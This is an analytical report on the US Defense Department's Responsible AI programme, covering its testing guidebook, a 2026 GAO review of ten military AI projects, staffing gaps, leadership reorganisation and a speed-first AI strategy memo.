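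Palmieri's emphasis on users is a good answer to this objection, and DoD's guidance supports it. The guidebook includes a question about whether a system's users helped define its performance measures, and it recommends that operators try systems early and often. But users can judge only what they see, and the analysts may be happy with a classifier that misses one vehicle in five because they never see the ones it misses. Its accuracy also matters to civilians on the road below, who are not its users. Independent tests are therefore still needed to establish that a system works, even if its users find it useful. In her reported remarks, Palmieri does not say which should prevail when user feedback and test results conflict.

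The lack of common standards is a more serious weakness. RAI UK's *Frameworks and Toolkits* (2025), from a British research programme, criticises responsible-AI toolkits for encouraging "checkbox compliance" and for lacking meaningful measures beyond self-assessment. The same criticism applies to SHIELD, because project teams answer the questions and set the thresholds themselves. CDAO promised benchmarks for common models and uses in later versions. According to Brooks's *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit*, the toolkit's evaluation tools and its dashboard for overseeing many projects were also still in development.

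DoD requires components to accredit models and data, which means formally approving them for a particular use. According to the guidebook, as of February 2025 there were no published procedures or standards for accrediting machine-learning models, and no official guidance on how to meet the requirement for their data. The guidebook provides good test methods but does not supply the missing procedures, standards or guidance.

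Many commands want to find vehicles in aerial images, so an independent test team could keep a shared set of images hidden from developers and test every candidate model on it. Commands could then compare the results, and each could decide with its own analysts how many false alarms to accept.

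## Checking whether it was done: what GAO found in 2026

A Senate report on the 2025 defence bill called for a review of how DoD carries out and oversees Responsible AI. Between 12 June and 14 August 2025, GAO asked ten DoD components about the kind of work the invented drone command would have to do, and it published its findings on 14 October 2026. Five of them were military services: the Army, Marine Corps, Navy, Space Force and Air Force. The other five were Cyber Command, Special Operations Command, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Each of the ten answered for one AI "use case", which GAO defines as a specific scenario in which DoD employs AI. The cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

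GAO warned against generalising from the answers to the rest of DoD. Even a random sample of ten would be too small: if four of the ten projects reported a problem, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from 12% to 74%. The respondents were also describing their own projects. Their answers can show that a problem exists somewhere in DoD, but not how common it is.

### What the ten projects reported

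All ten components had taken at least one step on governance, the tenet covering oversight structures. Nine had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities. At least two therefore had a body, or plans for one, but had not started to define what it would do.

Four respondents said that no requirements for their case were aligned with the Responsible AI tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that some of the ten projects were at an early stage, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the four may not have written many requirements yet, but this is when requirements are easiest to add. If the drone command signs a contract that does not cover test results, it will have to negotiate for them later. None of the four had broken a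 rule, because the tenets come from a memo and are, as Czyz put it, "not a department instruction".

Seven respondents said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Monitoring the drone classifier, for example, would take vehicles, flights and staff, and an official who does not know whether monitoring will happen has probably not budgeted for it. The other seven were describing plans, so their answers do not show that any monitoring has taken place.

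Six respondents said their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, which is what DoD asks projects to do. Four said theirs had not, and those answers are harder to interpret. A tool that sorts office documents may pose no serious operational risk, but a team can also report no risks because it never looked for them.

### What got in the way

A Marine Corps respondent told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. CDAO's toolkit is a public website, so a team working with secret imagery cannot record its system's weaknesses there. The team needs a copy on its own network, which someone must install and update. This is a serious gap, because systems that help find targets are among the most likely to be classified and also need the most careful testing.

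An Air Force respondent said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. A command can still test such a model on its own pictures and measure the error rate. But it can't complete a data card or find out whether the supplier trained the model on those pictures.

Components could have helped each other with such problems through the Responsible AI Working Council, the permanent forum that Hicks ordered in May 2021. CDAO officials acknowledged to GAO that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components said collaboration would have helped with problems they had during those months. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its work under the Pathway. The Air Force was building its own governance structure and struggled to find out what other components were doing.

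CDAO officials blamed the gap in council meetings on competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort to manage AI risks. The office's specialists did have several jobs at once. In late 2024 DefenseScoop reported that the people behind the Responsible AI toolkits would also help carry out a new White House memo on AI in national security. But CDAO released the generative AI toolkit on 11 December 2024, according to its *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), so that project explains the start of the gap better than the eight months that followed. The council resumed meetings in August 2025, but GAO found that it still had no charter and warned that meetings could lapse again.

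### A "very robust" toolkit and plan

In her September 2024 talk, Palmieri said that DoD had "a very robust, responsible AI toolkit and implementation pathway", according to GovCIO. That fairly describes the documents, but GAO's findings are about how much of the plan DoD has completed and whether projects apply it.

In April 2026, almost four years after Hicks signed the Pathway, CDAO's records listed 29 of the 64 tasks as unfinished. Unless the office had reopened some, at least 29 were also unfinished when Palmieri spoke, so her description was too generous if she meant that the work was nearly done. The count is a rough measure because naming a Responsible AI lead counts as much as writing a full set of contract clauses. The 35 finished tasks could represent much more or much less than half the work.

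The Responsible AI Division, the part of CDAO that runs the programme, was also short-staffed. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for it, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026 CDAO had filled three, a figure Oliverio (2026) also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. That is one person for every 126 AI use cases DoD had on record that month. The components have their own Responsible AI leads, but respondents told GAO that more access to expertise on the guidelines would help them.

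Some of these findings date from Palmieri's time in office and others from after she left in August 2025.

| Finding | Date | Palmieri's position |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on the ten use cases | June to August 2025 | Deputy head, in her last months |
| No council meetings | Late 2024 to August 2025 | Deputy head, and acting head for part of the period |
| Seven of ten posts empty | February 2026 | Had left six months earlier |
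| 29 of 64 tasks unfinished | April 2026 | Had left eight months earlier |

The findings from Palmieri's tenure do not show that she was personally at fault. CDAO officials attributed the council's lapse to the office's workload, not to a decision of hers, and the components were responsible for their own projects. The staffing figure cannot show how many posts were empty when she left, because the office was losing people at the time.

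### More than 1,000 applications, or 378 use cases

Palmieri also said in September 2024 that DoD had more than 1,000 AI applications. In February 2026, CDAO officials told GAO that DoD had reported 378 AI use cases. They said this count came from the data available, that they were seeking more, and that the true total was probably higher, so the lower figure does not show that DoD had cut its use of AI.

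The two figures may also count different things. A command might use one program to label drone images, another to find vehicles and a third to put them on a map, then report all three as a single use case. It is also unclear what Palmieri was counting, since GovConWire's *‘Kind of Like Electricity’* gives her figure as more than 1,000 AI "programs". She gave a total of $1.5 billion for all of them, an average of at most about $1.5 million each, so she was probably including many small projects. To work out what share of DoD's AI has been through Responsible AI checks, an auditor needs a total that counts the same thing each year.

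### CDAO under new management

DefenseScoop described Palmieri's departure as the latest in an "exodus" of senior leaders and technical employees from CDAO. On 14 August 2025, the last day of GAO's survey, Deputy Secretary of Defense Stephen Feinberg made the office report to the under secretary for research and engineering, who is also DoD's chief technology officer. CDAO's head had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary.

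Feinberg argued that putting AI strategy, development and use under one official would get new systems into the field sooner. DefenseScoop, which obtained the memo, reported in *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon’s AI enterprise* that a defence official promised the change would not add "review layers". Andrew Mapes, who was acting in Palmieri's old job by May 2026, said the change had let CDAO concentrate on delivering capabilities, partly because it no longer had to maintain its own business office, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

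The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move "an effective demotion". It quotes Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, as saying the message to the force was "This isn't a priority." As a precedent, it cites the Defense Innovation Unit, which once reported to the research and engineering chief too. Senior officials reportedly said this had "impeded its influence", and Congress later required the unit's director to report directly to the secretary.

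Shanahan's warning has not come true for AI as a whole, which DoD's leaders now treat as a main priority. In January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth further reorganised the department's technology offices, Shanahan told Breaking Defense that he liked "the alignment rationale", though he expected friction. The warning fits Responsible AI better. CDAO told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill its vacancies or grow during the office's restructuring after the move. Mapes's argument about the speed of delivery does not address this staffing problem.

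### Speed first

Feinberg had wanted a new AI strategy within 60 days. Hegseth issued one on 9 January 2026, about three months late. In the memo (Department of War, 2026), he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted suppliers' newest models in use within 30 days of public release. He named test and evaluation among the areas where DoD must eliminate "blockers", and he ordered a Barrier Removal Board that would meet monthly and could waive requirements not set by statute. The tenets and the Pathway rest on DoD's own authority, so the board could presumably waive them.

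Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that models are improving too quickly for DoD to rely on old ones. In a January speech that NPR quotes, he called it "unacceptable" that staffing and committee work took months and years. Delay can lead to deaths. If a new model would find vehicles that the current one misses, patrols remain exposed to those vehicles for each month the paperwork takes.

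This is a good argument against slow approvals, especially for low-risk tools, but a weaker one against testing, because nobody knows whether the new model finds more vehicles until someone measures it. Thirty days is also very little time when the drone command could need four months to collect its test pictures.

Hegseth also told CDAO to measure how quickly the strategy's main projects deploy, how much people use AI systems and how those systems affect missions. Whether a system keeps its funding will depend largely on its usage and its effect on missions. He did not ask for error rates. A classifier whose missed vehicles go unnoticed could still be widely used, although a good measure of its effect on missions might reveal the problem.

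The memo's paragraph on Responsible AI is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it, Hegseth wrote that DoD must not use models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers, and must use models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. He gave the acquisition office 180 days to start putting "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services, and told CDAO to bring all AI policy guidance into line with the memo.

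These demands cover what suppliers build into their models or forbid customers to do, whereas the 2020 principles cover how DoD itself develops and uses AI. A reasonable argument for the demand on usage policies is that public officials, not companies, should decide which lawful missions DoD carries out. But a lawful use can still be a bad one, and no law stops the drone command from running its daytime classifier on nighttime images. The memo does not repeal the principles, and GAO still describes Responsible AI as DoD's way of implementing them.

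### Two recommendations

GAO recommended that CDAO give the working council a charter that sets out roles, responsibilities and how often it meets. It also recommended that the office address the Responsible AI Division's staffing needs. DoD agreed to both by email. According to NPR, it had acted on neither by 22 October, only eight days after GAO published the review.

The charter should be easy to write, but staffing will be harder, given the vacancies CDAO had described. DoD has been slow to act on similar advice. In an earlier audit, GAO recommended that CDAO set a timeline for fully defining and identifying DoD's AI workforce. DoD partially agreed, sent a plan in August 2024 and said it needed more money, but it had provided nothing further by September 2025. GAO now suggests that Congress consider directing DoD to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI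 workforce.

On 13 November 2026 DoD renamed CDAO, the office responsible for all this, the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, points out that the new term does not change existing AI regulations, and DoD says the office's programmes will continue. But the office has removed most of its leadership from its website, which now lists only its head, Cameron Stanley, and Mapes. Pentagon spokespeople would not tell Vincent who runs Maven, and the leadership page lists no one as in charge of Responsible AI.
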